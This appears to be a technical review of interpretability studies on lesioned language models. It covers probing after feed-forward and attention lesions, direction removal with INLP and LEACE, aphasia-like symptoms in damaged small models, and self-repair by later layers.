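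A feed-forward block computes its output F(r) from the residual stream r alone, so it can't supply information that r lacks. It can only make information easier to read, for example by turning a combination of several coordinates into a single one. An ideal probe of unlimited complexity would do at least as well on r as on r + F(r). Zeroing the block can therefore make information harder for a linear probe to read at the damaged site, but it can't remove information there.

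How much removing a block lowers a probe's accuracy depends on what the block contributed. In Hernandez and Andreas's experiments, a probe's part-of-speech accuracy rose from 84 per cent at BERT's first layer to 88 per cent at the fourth. Removing one feed-forward block in that range would probably lower a refitted probe's accuracy at that site by no more than a few points.

Attention lesions, by contrast, can remove information from a token's state. If the damaged layer is the one that carries "plural" from "keys" to "cabinet", the state at "cabinet" does not receive it at that layer, and a probe refitted on that state fails. The information is still present at "keys", and a later layer may carry it over. Partial and noisy lesions also weaken the argument, because the damaged block still adds something to r, and a large wrong addition can hide what r contains.

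The argument stops holding after the damaged block. The next block receives r instead of r + F(r), and what that block adds can cancel the property or make it harder to read. For example, if a property is stored as +1 or −1 in one coordinate and a later block adds the opposite value, both cases end at 0. Features that later layers would have built from F(r) may never form. Lesions spread over the whole network can have these effects at every layer. After Cui and colleagues applied such a lesion, their newly trained probes did worse on every task.

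Later layers can also make information linearly readable again. Elazar and colleagues made part of speech linearly unreadable at one of BERT's 12 layers, ran the remaining layers, and trained new probes on them. The new probes scored 6 to 13 points below normal when the intervention was in one of the first seven layers, and 17 to 46 points below normal when it was later. The early layers may have kept enough traces of each word's identity for the rest of the network to work out its part of speech again.

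A second version of the experiment, in which a mask token replaced each word whose part of speech the probe had to identify, fits this explanation. After an intervention at layer 2, probes on later layers were only 33 to 42 per cent accurate, compared with 32 per cent for always choosing the most common tag.

### Removing directions instead of weights

Elazar and colleagues' intervention wasn't a lesion of weights. They deleted directions from the hidden states with a projection, which for a single direction w of length 1 is

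h′ = h − (h · w)w.

This sets the component of the state along w to zero, regardless of which earlier layer wrote it, and leaves the other components and the weights unchanged. Lesioning a feed-forward block removes everything the block adds to the state, in all directions, but does not remove what other blocks have added.

A lesion could partly reproduce the projection by changing the block's down matrix so that its output has no component along w. To match the full projection, the researcher would have to do the same to the embeddings and to every earlier block that writes to the residual stream.

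The result of a projection experiment doesn't predict the effect of a lesion, because a property can withstand one and be vulnerable to the other. In a small transformer that Jiang trained to track how deeply brackets are nested, the four attention heads of the first layer behaved almost identically, so a lesion to one of them would probably do little harm. Yet projecting 32 directions out of that layer's output reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by 83 per cent.

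Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2026) used both kinds of probe to test whether a projection removes the identity of a language. Their four models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, well above the small range. They averaged the hidden states for each language over 7,500 mathematics problems in 11 languages and found the 10 directions that separate the averages. They then removed these directions from the hidden states for 250 different problems in the same languages and tested whether probes could still identify the language. They kept all translations of a problem together in either the training set or the test set.

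| Model | Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Frozen probe, 10 random directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% | 100% | 100% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7% | 100% | 100% |

Refitted probes never scored below 99.7 per cent at any layer or setting tested, while probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 9 per cent, the level expected from guessing. Someone using only the frozen probe might have concluded that three of the four models had lost most of their information about language.

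The frozen probe's failure wasn't specific to language. When Punglia and colleagues deleted the 10 directions with the most variance, which they found without using language labels, the probe's accuracy fell to between 19 and 36 per cent in the same three models. The random control deletes the same number of directions but far less of the variance, so it is too weak to rule out that the probe fails because so much variance is removed.

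The refitted probe's perfect score came from problems other than the 7,500 used to find the 10 deleted directions. Deleting those directions gives all 11 languages the same average state on the 7,500 problems. A linear probe trained on them could then do little better than guess, because no weighted sum of coordinates would differ between languages on average. On the other problems, the averages evidently still differed. The experiment therefore shows that directions found on one set of texts miss language information in another, which matters for anyone who finds a "grammar subspace" on one corpus and deletes it on a second. Punglia and colleagues didn't pass the edited states on to later layers in this test, so it doesn't show whether the models use the surviving information.

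Jiang tested both readability and use in much smaller models. The main experiments used transformers and four kinds of recurrent network, which carry a running state forward instead of using attention. Each model had four layers, 128 coordinates and at most about 830,000 parameters. The tasks were to track bracket depth, parity (whether the number of 1s so far is odd) and the order of three objects as they were repeatedly rearranged.

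Researchers often delete the one direction a probe has found and measure how far task accuracy falls. They treat a large fall as evidence that the model needs the property the probe detects, and a small one as evidence that it doesn't. Jiang deleted this direction and refitted the probe. In 58 of 60 trained models, the refitted probe's accuracy was within 2 points of the original probe's.

An example with two coordinates shows why neither conclusion follows. Suppose the state stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y), so the frozen probe fails but a refitted one succeeds. The model's task accuracy collapses if it also reads the first copy and is unchanged if it reads the second. Both patterns occurred. The deletion reduced the models' accuracy by close to a third on bracket depth and by at most 4.9 per cent on the other two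 tasks. However, an appendix lists losses of 19 and 32 per cent for two models on parity, so the size of the effect on the task is less certain than the refitting result.

### Does the model use what a probe can read?

A probe can detect a property in a model's representations that the model never uses. Elazar and colleagues cite work by Ravichander and colleagues, who found that models encode linguistic properties even when their training task doesn't require them. A lesion could therefore remove a property that a probe can detect without affecting the model's language, or leave the property intact while the language deteriorates. Probing alone can't show whether the model uses a property, so the usual approach is to remove the property and see whether the model's behaviour changes, as amnesic probing does.

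Elazar and colleagues removed linguistic properties from BERT's representations with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it used, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until no new probe did better than choosing the most common label. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

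Probes on BERT's hidden states identified where phrases start with 85 per cent accuracy and where they end with 83 per cent. Yet removing the information about phrase starts slightly raised word-prediction accuracy, from 94.0 to 94.2 per cent, and removing the information about phrase ends raised it to 94.3. Removing fine-grained part of speech, which a probe identified with 89.5 per cent accuracy, cut word-prediction accuracy to 12.3 per cent. Across six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage from removal (0.085), although six properties are too few to establish much. The information was removed at the last layer, so an earlier layer may already have used the phrase boundaries.

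The damage varied by type of word. When the words were masked, removing coarse part-of-speech information cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78 to 4 per cent and on determiners from 82 to 17, but on nouns only from 43 to 34. In one set of examples, the model's predictions changed from "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final".

The weakness of this experiment is that removing the grammatical relations between words meant deleting 738 of the 768 directions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test with INLP for three properties. For two of them, deleting random directions did more harm than deleting the targeted ones. They then tried two methods that delete fewer directions. Mean projection deletes, for each label, the direction from the average of all other states to the average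 of the states with that label. LEACE, a related method, is proven to remove all linear information about the property.

| Property removed from BERT | Method | Directions deleted | Word accuracy, targeted | Word accuracy, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | INLP, original study | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Grammatical relation | mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Fine part of speech | INLP, original study | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
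| Fine part of speech | mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Coarse part of speech | INLP, original study | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Coarse part of speech | mean projection | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |

The intact model's accuracy was 94.1 per cent. The later results support the claim that BERT uses part of speech, since random deletions of the same size did almost nothing. The effect is smaller in these results, though, at 29 points for the fine tags instead of 82. LEACE gave somewhat smaller losses than mean projection. After either method, newly trained probes scored close to what always guessing the most common label would give, so the smaller damage wasn't due to much readable information being left behind.

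Removing a property may also remove others that correlate with it. To check this, both teams gave the correct labels back to the model as extra input and retrained its output layer. After mean projection, word accuracy returned to about 97 per cent for all three properties. After INLP, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recovered only 87 per cent for grammatical relations, which suggests that the larger deletion had also removed other information.

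Jiang applied INLP to the small networks, with a limit of 100 directions, and to two pretrained models fine-tuned on the tasks, with a limit of 256. The losses in this selection of the results are shares of each model's above-chance task accuracy, averaged over four training runs:

| Model and task | Refitted probe after deletion (chance) | Task accuracy lost, targeted | Task accuracy lost, random |
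|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, parity | 65.6% (50) | 94.5% | 0.1% |
| Transformer, rearrangements | 19.4% (16.7) | 96.8% | 3.9% |
| Transformer, bracket depth | 31.4% (9.1) | 93.2% | 58.6% |
| LSTM, parity | 85.9% (50) | 96.5% | 0.0% |
| Mamba, parity | 51.2% (50) | 46.4% | 0.0% |
| Pythia-160M, parity | 53.8% (50) | 71.3% | 2.4% |

Jiang concludes that the model mostly relies on the readable representations to do the task, although deleting one direction had suggested otherwise. The comparison with random deletions supports this for parity and rearrangements. For bracket depth, deleting 100 of 128 coordinates at random does so much damage that only the smaller deletion of 32 directions is informative.

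The LSTM, one of the recurrent networks, is a problem for this reading. After the erasure, a new probe could still tell odd from even 86 per cent of the time, but the network itself had lost nearly all its ability to do so. Since the property was still largely available, the loss can't show that the network needed it. By the paper's own argument about single directions, the loss shows only that the network depended on how the property was stored. Jiang acknowledges that many of the erasures were incomplete, and treats the losses in the pretrained models as lower bounds on the losses complete erasure would cause.

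One Mamba run gave the opposite result. After 23 directions were deleted, a new probe scored 51.4 per cent, yet the model solved parity as well as before. The deletion was at the last layer, which is followed by at most a normalisation step and a linear output layer. A possible explanation is that the length of the state still depended on parity. A linear probe can't read a vector's length, but a normalisation step that divides by the length would let it affect the output. This case shows that information can remain in the model even when no linear probe can read it.

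### Probes on pruned models

Pruning resembles a lesion more closely than projection does. In *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) asked whether a language model could lose its linguistic information and still predict words well. They trained RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, removed different fractions of its weights, reset the remaining weights to their starting values and trained them again. Then they fitted new probes.

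Removing up to 60 per cent of the weights barely affected word prediction. Beyond that, probe scores generally fell as prediction got worse, though scores for part of speech fell more slowly than scores for types of phrase. Each pruned network was retrained before it was tested, so these results don't show what happens immediately after a lesion.

Their breakdown by word frequency does apply to lesions, because it shows how a refitted probe can hide damage. Up to 40 per cent pruning, part-of-speech accuracy stayed almost constant for words that were common in the probe's training data but fell for words that were rare in it, regardless of how often the words appeared in RoBERTa's own training data. The probe had probably learned the usual tags of common words, which made up for poorer hidden states. Nikoulina and colleagues argue that comparing two networks with the same kind of probe cancels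 out the probe's contribution, but this finding suggests that it doesn't cancel completely. For a lesioned model, testing the refitted probe on words missing from its training data would expose this kind of damage.

They also proved a theorem about when removing a property must make prediction worse. Let ρ be the share of a sentence's information that its tags contain. A hidden state with no information about the tags can contain at most 1 − ρ of the sentence's information. If that is less than the information the intact state contained about the word the model has to predict, prediction must get worse.

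This condition is very hard to meet for ordinary sentences. Suppose a 20-word sentence contains 120 bits of information and one word contains 10. The limit matters only if 120(1 − ρ) is below 10, so the part-of-speech tags would have to contain more than about 92 per cent of the information in the sentence, and they contain far less. Experimental results from BERT provide better support, since removing properties more closely tied to the text did more harm.

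*The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) tested compressed models on the same questions in two formats and found that aggressively pruned models often failed to generate an answer that they still picked from a list. The information seems to survive but to have become hard to use. This result is weaker evidence than a probe on the hidden states, because the list supplies the answer and the model only has to rank it above the alternatives.

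### Testing use in a lesioned model

The same combination of probing and removal would work on a lesioned model. Hernandez and Andreas used it to make linear changes to BERT's last layer that specifically impaired agreement between nouns and verbs. Suppose a lesion makes a small model prefer "is" to "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", but a refitted probe at "cabinet" still classifies the subject as plural. A researcher could use LEACE to remove the subject's number from the hidden state at "cabinet", run the rest of the lesioned model, and measure its preference again over many sentences.

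If the preference for the correct verb falls further after the removal, and removing a random subspace of the same size has no such effect, the lesioned model was still using some of the information. If nothing changes, it probably wasn't using what the probe could read at that position. The test works only if the lesioned model still prefers the correct verb to some degree, since a model that already chooses at random can't get much worse. A milder lesion would leave more room to detect a change. The intact model needs the same test, because if the removal has no effect there either, the model never relied on that information at "cabinet", and the lesion can't have stopped it from doing so.

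## What was found inside small models with attention or feed-forward lesions?

Roll and colleagues made the most direct comparison of attention and feed-forward lesions in small models. They found that feed-forward lesions moved the hidden states further and lowered their rank more than attention lesions did, while simple probes worked almost as well as before. These measurements take up only about a page of the appendices, and the rest of the study is about the text that lesioned models generate.

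### The main experiment

The five models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2-1B and OLMo 2-1B, and the instruction-tuned Gemma 3-1B. Instruction tuning is further training to answer requests. The team lesioned one matrix in one layer at a time and gave each lesioned model 20 short prompts, such as "Tell me about your first job" and "Are witnesses questioned by police?". Each reply was up to 80 tokens long, and a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked it for 21 symptoms of aphasia. This produced 112,426 scored replies. The main tests use the 44,527 that remain after removing repeats of the same prompt and lesion.

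At least one symptom appeared in 59.4 per cent of replies after feed-forward lesions and in 56.8 per cent after attention lesions. The figures for open-ended prompts show that most of these symptoms don't come from the damage. These figures are average rates per symptom, in per cent, and the last column of the table covers stories told by people with aphasia.

| Type of symptom | Intact models | Lesioned models | People with aphasia |
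|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 4.4 | 4.3 | 18.3 |
| Syntactic | 1.1 | 1.3 | 17.7 |
| Fluency | 0.0 | 1.3 | 15.0 |
| Phonological | 0.0 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Other (repetition loops, stock phrases, drifting off topic) | 32.3 | 33.4 | 14.2 |

Averaged over all lesions, the damaged models have only slightly more symptoms than the intact ones. Many of the lesions were mild or in late layers, and had little effect. The high rate of "other" symptoms largely reflects how undamaged models behave under greedy decoding. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* used a repetition penalty because even unlesioned base models loop without one. In Roll and colleagues' study, instruction-tuned models had 81 per cent fewer symptoms than base models.

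The table also shows why the team concluded that lesioned models and patients are largely different. Trouble finding words appeared in 22.2 per cent of the human samples but 0.3 per cent of the models' replies. The kind of lesion may explain part of this difference. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* used a classifier to search for lesions that made a model's text resemble a chosen type of aphasia. Silencing attention heads succeeded in 38 of 42 settings, while zeroing weights with the same classifier as a guide succeeded in 25.

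### Differences by component and depth

Roll and colleagues subtracted the 21 symptom rates after attention lesions from those after feed-forward lesions in the same model and layer at the same severity. Averaged over all 360 combinations, these differences formed a vector 3.73 percentage points long (95 per cent interval 2.45 to 5.66), about the size of the change from one severity to the next. For full lesions alone, the length was 8.05 points.

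The symptom "unclear meaning" was 2.72 points more common after feed-forward lesions and accounts for just over half of the squared length. Of the eight largest differences, only this one and false starts, which were 0.98 points more common after feed-forward lesions, remained significant after correction for multiple tests. False starts are a fluency symptom, so this result is hard to reconcile with the team's summary that attention damage disproportionately impairs fluency.

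Of the 35 ways to split the seven matrices into groups of three and four, separating the feed-forward matrices from the attention matrices gave the largest distance. The second-largest, 3.27 points, came from grouping the output matrix with the feed-forward matrices. Fully lesioning the value matrix is equivalent to fully lesioning the output matrix, so only partial lesions can have separated the two.

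The difference had the same general direction in all five models. The team reports a p-value of 0.091 when each model counts as one observation and 0.333 when each family does, and calls these tests underpowered. Neither could have reached significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. Such a test randomly reverses the sign of each model's difference. Five models give 32 combinations of signs, two of which always match the observed result, so the p-value can't fall below 2/32, or about 0.06.

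Symptoms also varied with the depth of the lesion. Among lesions of at least 75 per cent severity, those in the earliest layers most often led to missing function words, missing word endings and shortened sentences. Several semantic symptoms peaked in the first half of the network, while phonological symptoms and hesitations peaked at about 60 per cent of its depth. The team suggests that later layers may handle the mechanics of putting content into words. The late peaks are based on few cases, because phonological symptoms occurred in only 0.2 per cent of replies on average. The depth map also rescales every symptom to its own maximum, so it does not show which symptoms were more common.

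The team also ran intact and lesioned Gemma on the same 50 replies from people with aphasia and 50 from people without, and computed the average log-probability per token. For speakers without aphasia, it was −11.27 in the intact model, −10.58 without the layer-10 key matrix and −8.54 without the layer-10 gate matrix. By this measure, the lesions made the model better at predicting human speech, but the intact model was very poor at it. If these are natural logarithms, the intact model's score of −12.99 on the speech of people with aphasia was worse than the −12.48 it would have got by giving every token in its vocabulary the same probability. The team attributes the improvement to the lesioned models putting more probability on common words such as articles. The difference in log-probability between the two groups of speakers hardly changed.

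### What happened to the hidden states

The internal measurements compare feed-forward lesions mostly with key lesions. The text and captions leave several details open.

| Measurement | Feed-forward lesion | Attention lesion | Model | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak distance from the intact states | about 10 times the key figure | key | Qwen2.5-3B | distance formula, severity, lesioned layers |
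| Peak distance from the intact states | about 2 times the key figure | key | Gemma 3-1B | distance formula, severity, lesioned layers |
| Mean CKA with the intact states | 0.933 | 0.976 (key) | not named | layers, tokens, ordinary or debiased CKA |
| Drop in rank | 0.40 | 0.10 (matrix not named) | not named | type of rank, unit |
| Change in probe accuracy | under 2% | under 2% | not named | property, frozen or refitted probe |

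The missing unit matters most for rank. If 0.40 is a fraction, feed-forward lesions removed 40 per cent of the dimensions, which would be drastic. If it is a number of dimensions, they removed less than half of one, out of what may be dozens or hundreds. The four-to-one ratio is the same either way, but it is only interesting if 0.40 is a fraction.

CKA is easier to interpret because a bound in AttnDiff converts each score into a minimum change in the centred table of dot products between tokens. A score of 0.933 means the table changed by at least 18 per cent, and a score of 0.976 means it changed by at least 11 per cent. Neither change is negligible, but the team reports no CKA for random lesions, so there is no baseline to compare them with.

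If the figures belong together, the states moved and lost rank while coarse properties stayed readable. A refitted probe should still work after the loss of one block, since the rest of the residual stream remains. Roll and colleagues appropriately conclude only that the lesions did not erase linearly readable features at the resolution of these probes.

Much of the movement may also have been a shift common to all tokens. Part of a feed-forward block's output is the same for every token, and a full gate lesion removes the whole output, including that part. A direct distance includes this shift, but CKA subtracts it, and a refitted probe can compensate for it by moving its threshold.

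The sizes of the effects fit this explanation. For small changes, 1 − CKA grows roughly with the square of the change, so moving the states ten times as far in the same way would make it up to 100 times as large. The reported values are 0.067 and 0.024, a ratio of 2.8. This comparison is loose because one value is a peak and the other a mean, and they may come from different models.

The drop in rank means that either the tokens' states became less varied or one direction grew relative to the others. A shift common to all the states is not enough to explain it.

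The first token could have inflated the tenfold figure. Its state is often enormous, and an early feed-forward lesion can shrink it, while a key lesion can't change it. If the feed-forward lesions did shrink it, distances that include the first token would be far larger for them than for key lesions. But shrinking that state should also raise the measured rank, and the rank fell. Recomputing the distances without the first token would show whether it inflated the figure.

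### The patching check

The team also tried activation patching in Qwen2.5-3B, on three prompts. They copied activations from the intact model into the lesioned one as it ran, then measured how much the two models' outputs still differed. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of next-token probabilities and is 0 when they are equal.

Gate lesions started from a higher divergence than key lesions, but the recovery curves were otherwise similar. The similarity may follow from the architecture. Restoring every token's state at a layer after the lesion gives all later layers their normal input, and their weights are intact, so the output recovers completely whatever the lesion was. Only a narrower patch, such as one token or one block's output, could reveal different routes. The team presents the result as a check on the size of the disturbance and doesn't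 claim a separate mechanism.

### Why gate and up lesions look alike

The CKA curves for gate and up lesions nearly coincide. At full severity the two lesions are equivalent, so the curves should coincide exactly. Rounding can't explain a difference, because zero times any ordinary number is exactly zero. The text doesn't give the severity, but if the curves really differ slightly, the lesions were probably partial, and the near-match would then be a finding about the model.

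Roll and colleagues remark that the behavioural results differ among the three feed-forward matrices, although CKA doesn't distinguish them. That can only be true of partial lesions. Their finding that lesions to the down matrix produced the most symptoms must also come from partial lesions.

Their control experiment on the first 13 layers of Gemma contains a direct comparison:

| Lesion | Replies with any symptom | Average length | Share of distinct words | Rate of "other" symptoms |
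|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, 75% | 100% | 22.1 | 0.365 | 80.0% |
| Up, 75% | 100% | 40.7 | 0.309 | 100% |
| Gate, 100% | 90% | 1.0 | 0.050 | 61.7% |
| Up, 100% | 90% | 1.0 | 0.050 | 61.7% |

The full gate and up lesions match in every column, as the algebra requires. This is weak confirmation, because any two lesions that reduced the model to the same punctuation mark would also match. The team describes the output as nothing but punctuation, and an average length of 1.0 and a distinct share of 0.050 are what 20 identical one-word replies would give. Full gate and up lesions in a single layer, where the replies still vary, would be a better test.

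### Key against gate is not attention against feed-forward

The tenfold and twofold figures compare two different kinds of damage. After a full key lesion in Gemma, attention still produces an average of the values, whereas after a full gate lesion the feed-forward block produces nothing. A fair comparison for the gate lesion is a full value or output lesion, which removes the attention update.

Suppose that for some token the intact attention block adds (3, 1), uniform attention would add (2, 2), and the feed-forward block adds (4, 3).

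| Full lesion | Update before | Update after | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | 1.4 |
| Value or output | (3, 1) | (0, 0) | 3.2 |
| Gate, up or down | (4, 3) | (0, 0) | 5.0 |

The gate lesion moves the state 3.5 times as far as the key lesion but only 1.6 times as far as the output lesion, so more than half of the apparent gap between attention and feed-forward damage would come from choosing to lesion the key matrix. A key lesion could also move the state farther than an output lesion if uniform attention added a large vector in the wrong direction. Roll and colleagues don't report distances for value and output lesions, which would show how much of their gap comes from the choice of matrix.

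Key lesions also differ between the two models. In Qwen2.5, the key bias survives the lesion and still makes the attention scores vary with distance. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists this bias for all the dense models in the series, including the 3B one. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) reports that in a middle layer of one Qwen2.5 model, the query bias was on average 2.17 times as long as the part of the query that depends on the text. After a key lesion, attention in Qwen2.5 therefore probably follows a largely fixed pattern of distances. That may be a mild lesion for heads that mostly attend to tokens a few positions back anyway, and it could be one reason the gap is ten to one in Qwen and only two to one in Gemma.

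According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the model normalises both the input and the output of each block. If uniform attention produces a small average vector, the second normalisation rescales it to its usual length, so a key lesion in Gemma changes the direction of the attention update more than its size.

The same normalisation changes what severity means. Under the rough assumption that products of weights and inputs behave like independent random numbers, an output or down matrix at severity s produces an update whose direction has a cosine of √(1 − s) with the intact one. Restoring its length then gives a change of √(2 − 2√(1 − s)) times the size of the intact update:

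| Severity | Change without output normalisation (Llama) | Change with it (Gemma, OLMo 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 0.75 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In three of the five models, a lesion of severity 0.75 leaves a full-length update that is mostly noise, while a lesion of severity 1 removes the update. The immediate change is no larger at severity 1 than at 0.75.

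### Matching lesions by their effect

Feed-forward lesions might simply be larger than attention lesions, so the team tried to compare lesions of equal effect. They used lesions of all seven matrices in four layers each of Gemma 3-1B and Llama 3.2-1B, at four severities. They paired each of the 96 feed-forward lesions with the attention lesion in the same layer that moved the last token's final-layer state by the most similar amount, averaged over the 20 prompts. They repeated the matching using the KL divergence of the next-token probabilities, and then using both measures together.

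| Matched on | Typical mismatch | Median distance between symptom profiles | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | 1% | 28.3 points | 17.0 | 46.2 |
| Next-token probabilities | 5% | 28.3 points | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| Both | 7% and 5% | 27.2 points | 16.7 | 39.8 |

The two lesions in each matched pair moved the final hidden state by amounts within a factor of 1.8 of each other, so even the most disruptive of the 96 feed-forward lesions had an attention lesion in the same layer that moved it at least 56 per cent as far. Attention damage as a whole is evidently not ten times milder in these two models, at least by the last layer. The team doesn't list which attention matrices supplied the matches. If they were mainly value and output matrices, the gap between key and gate lesions would look specific to key lesions.

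The symptom distances are harder to interpret. Roll and colleagues take them as evidence that the profiles differ for reasons other than the size of the disturbance. But the 28.3 points can't be compared with the 3.73 points of the main result, which averages over hundreds of lesions, because each matched profile is based on only 20 replies and such profiles differ by chance. The two most common symptoms, repetition loops and drifting off topic, occurred in 43.4 and 39.4 per cent of all replies. If replies varied independently, these two symptoms alone would produce a distance of about 22 points between two lesions with identical underlying rates. The real figure is probably lower, because both lesions get the same prompts.

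The comparison lacks a baseline, which would be the distance between two attention lesions, or two feed-forward lesions, matched in the same way. The closest substitute is the mask check on Gemma, where two random masks on the same matrix gave profiles 13.5 points apart. That isn't far below Gemma's 17.0, although the check used a different scorer and only ten symptoms.

Another problem is that, for the 72 partial lesions among the 96, the state distance and the symptoms in a pair may belong to different lesions. The team took the symptoms from the original experiment but measured the states in new runs, which didn't necessarily use the same random masks. Restricting the comparison to the 24 full lesions would avoid this, but it would leave eight distinct cases because full lesions of gate, up and down are equivalent. The team lists matching by the change at every layer, over all models and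 severities, as future work.

### Masks and scorers

The choice of mask affected the text nearly as much as the choice of component, and the effects of feed-forward lesions varied more between masks. In layer 10 of Gemma at 75 per cent severity, the standard deviation of average reply length across masks was 2.79 for the feed-forward gate matrix and 0.74 for the attention key matrix. The team doesn't report how much the hidden-state measurements varied between masks, so it's unclear how much of the difference in CKA or rank would remain with a new mask.

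The symptom scores are also limited by their scorer, Gemini, which is about as reliable as a human expert, though neither is very reliable. In *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2025) had speech-language pathologists mark 561 texts from patients and lesioned models, with more than one expert marking 82 of them. Agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.286 between experts and 0.255 between Gemini and the experts' majority view.

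The details depend on which model does the scoring. Gemini and a smaller model, Gemma 4 E2B, both scored a balanced sample from the 2026 experiment, and their scores showed differences of similar size between key and feed-forward lesions (9.16 and 9.86 points). But the two difference vectors had a cosine of −0.38, so the scores partly conflicted on which lesions cause which symptoms. Agreement between Gemini and a third scorer, Qwen, was 0.026, hardly better than chance.

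The list of symptoms also affects the results. When Gemma ran without its first 13 key matrices, symptoms were scored in 80 per cent of its replies in one scoring run and 20 per cent in another that used only ten symptoms.

The strongest behavioural evidence for a difference between attention and feed-forward lesions comes from a test that needed no scorer to judge the replies. Roll and colleagues computed ten simple features of each reply, such as the share of repeated words and how much of the prompt it reused. The average profiles for the two lesion types differed by 0.295 standard deviations over all lesions and by 0.741 over full lesions, and both differences were statistically significant. These features don't measure whether a reply makes sense.

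### Larger models

In Qwen2.5-3B, the team lesioned the key, gate and up matrices of layers 7, 18 and 28 at 75 per cent severity and tested the model on 70 items about syntax and meaning. The gate lesion in layer 7 lowered accuracy by 52.5 points on syntax and 30.0 on meaning. The average drops over the three layers were 17.5 and 10.0 points, exactly a third of the layer 7 drops, so the gate lesions in layers 18 and 28 had no net effect. Key and up lesions left accuracy near normal.

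The team takes this as evidence that attention and feed-forward damage have different effects. The results look more like a contrast between one gate lesion and all the other lesions, since the up matrix belongs to the feed-forward block but behaved like the key matrix. A partial gate lesion can let through signals that the gate normally blocks, which may be why it did so much more harm than a partial up lesion. An unlucky choice of mask could also explain the difference. A loss of 52.5 points would reduce even a perfect score to 47.5, below the 50 expected from guessing between two sentences, so the model may have stopped giving usable answers to some of the items.

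At 7 billion parameters, well above the small range, a 20-item version of this test found no loss of accuracy, and single-layer lesions produced no detectable symptoms on the usual prompts. When several layers were lesioned at once at 25 per cent severity, gate lesions caused repetition loops in 41 per cent of replies, compared with 2 per cent for key lesions. With key lesions, replies stayed near normal until 75 per cent severity. However, the same severity affects far more weights in a gate matrix than in a key matrix. Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 both let several heads share the same keys, which keeps the key matrices small. In Gemma 3-1B, a gate matrix has 27 times as many weights as a key matrix, so 25 per cent of a gate matrix is still nine times as many weights as 75 per cent of a key matrix.

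## Do later layers compensate for a lesion?

Later layers often make up for part of what a lesion removes, even without retraining. Researchers call this self-repair, and it can make the damage at the output much smaller than at the lesioned site. Small models compensate almost completely on one simple task, but a search for a substitute circuit on another task found almost nothing.

### Direct and total effects

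A lesion affects the logits (the scores of the possible next tokens before the softmax) both directly and by changing what later components add to them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) separates the two using terms from the study of causation. The direct effect of a lesion on a token's logit is the change that would occur if every later component's output stayed as it was in the intact model, and the total effect is the change that actually occurs. Self-repair is the total effect minus the direct effect.

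Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit of the correct next token, and a researcher zeroes the head.

| Contribution to the logit | Intact | Lesioned, later parts unchanged | Lesioned, later parts respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesioned head | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A later head | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| A later feed-forward block | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Everything else | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Change in final rescaling | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
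| Logit | 4.8 | 2.8 | 4.2 |

The direct effect is −2.0 and the total effect is −0.6, so self-repair is 1.4. The later head provides 0.7 of this by adding more, the feed-forward block provides 0.5 by subtracting less, and the remaining 0.2 comes from the normalisation step before the output matrix.

### How the loss shrinks

Normalisation divides the last hidden state by a factor proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens that state, because the head's output tends to point in the same direction as the rest, and dividing by a smaller factor then enlarges whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derived the size of this effect for a head with no other components after it:

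change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · direct effect

Here S and S′ are the factors before and after the lesion. With a logit of 10, a direct effect of −0.5 and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2 per cent change in length offsets nearly two fifths of the 0.5 drop, although no other component has taken over the head's function.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and several models. The figure covers only the 2 per cent of tokens on which each head has its largest direct effect. The individual percentages were so erratic that Rushing and Nanda capped each one between 0 and 100 before averaging. They treat the result as a sign that the mechanism exists rather than a precise measurement.

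The best-known example of other heads becoming more active comes from GPT-2 small. In a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom handed the book to", three heads contribute much of the increase in the logit of "Anna". When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) silenced these three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the margin between the right and wrong names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while eight known backup heads raised their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When the team held the eight at their intact outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. The backups kept about 80 per cent of their growth in importance when the team fixed the normalisation factors at their intact values, so rescaling doesn't explain this response.

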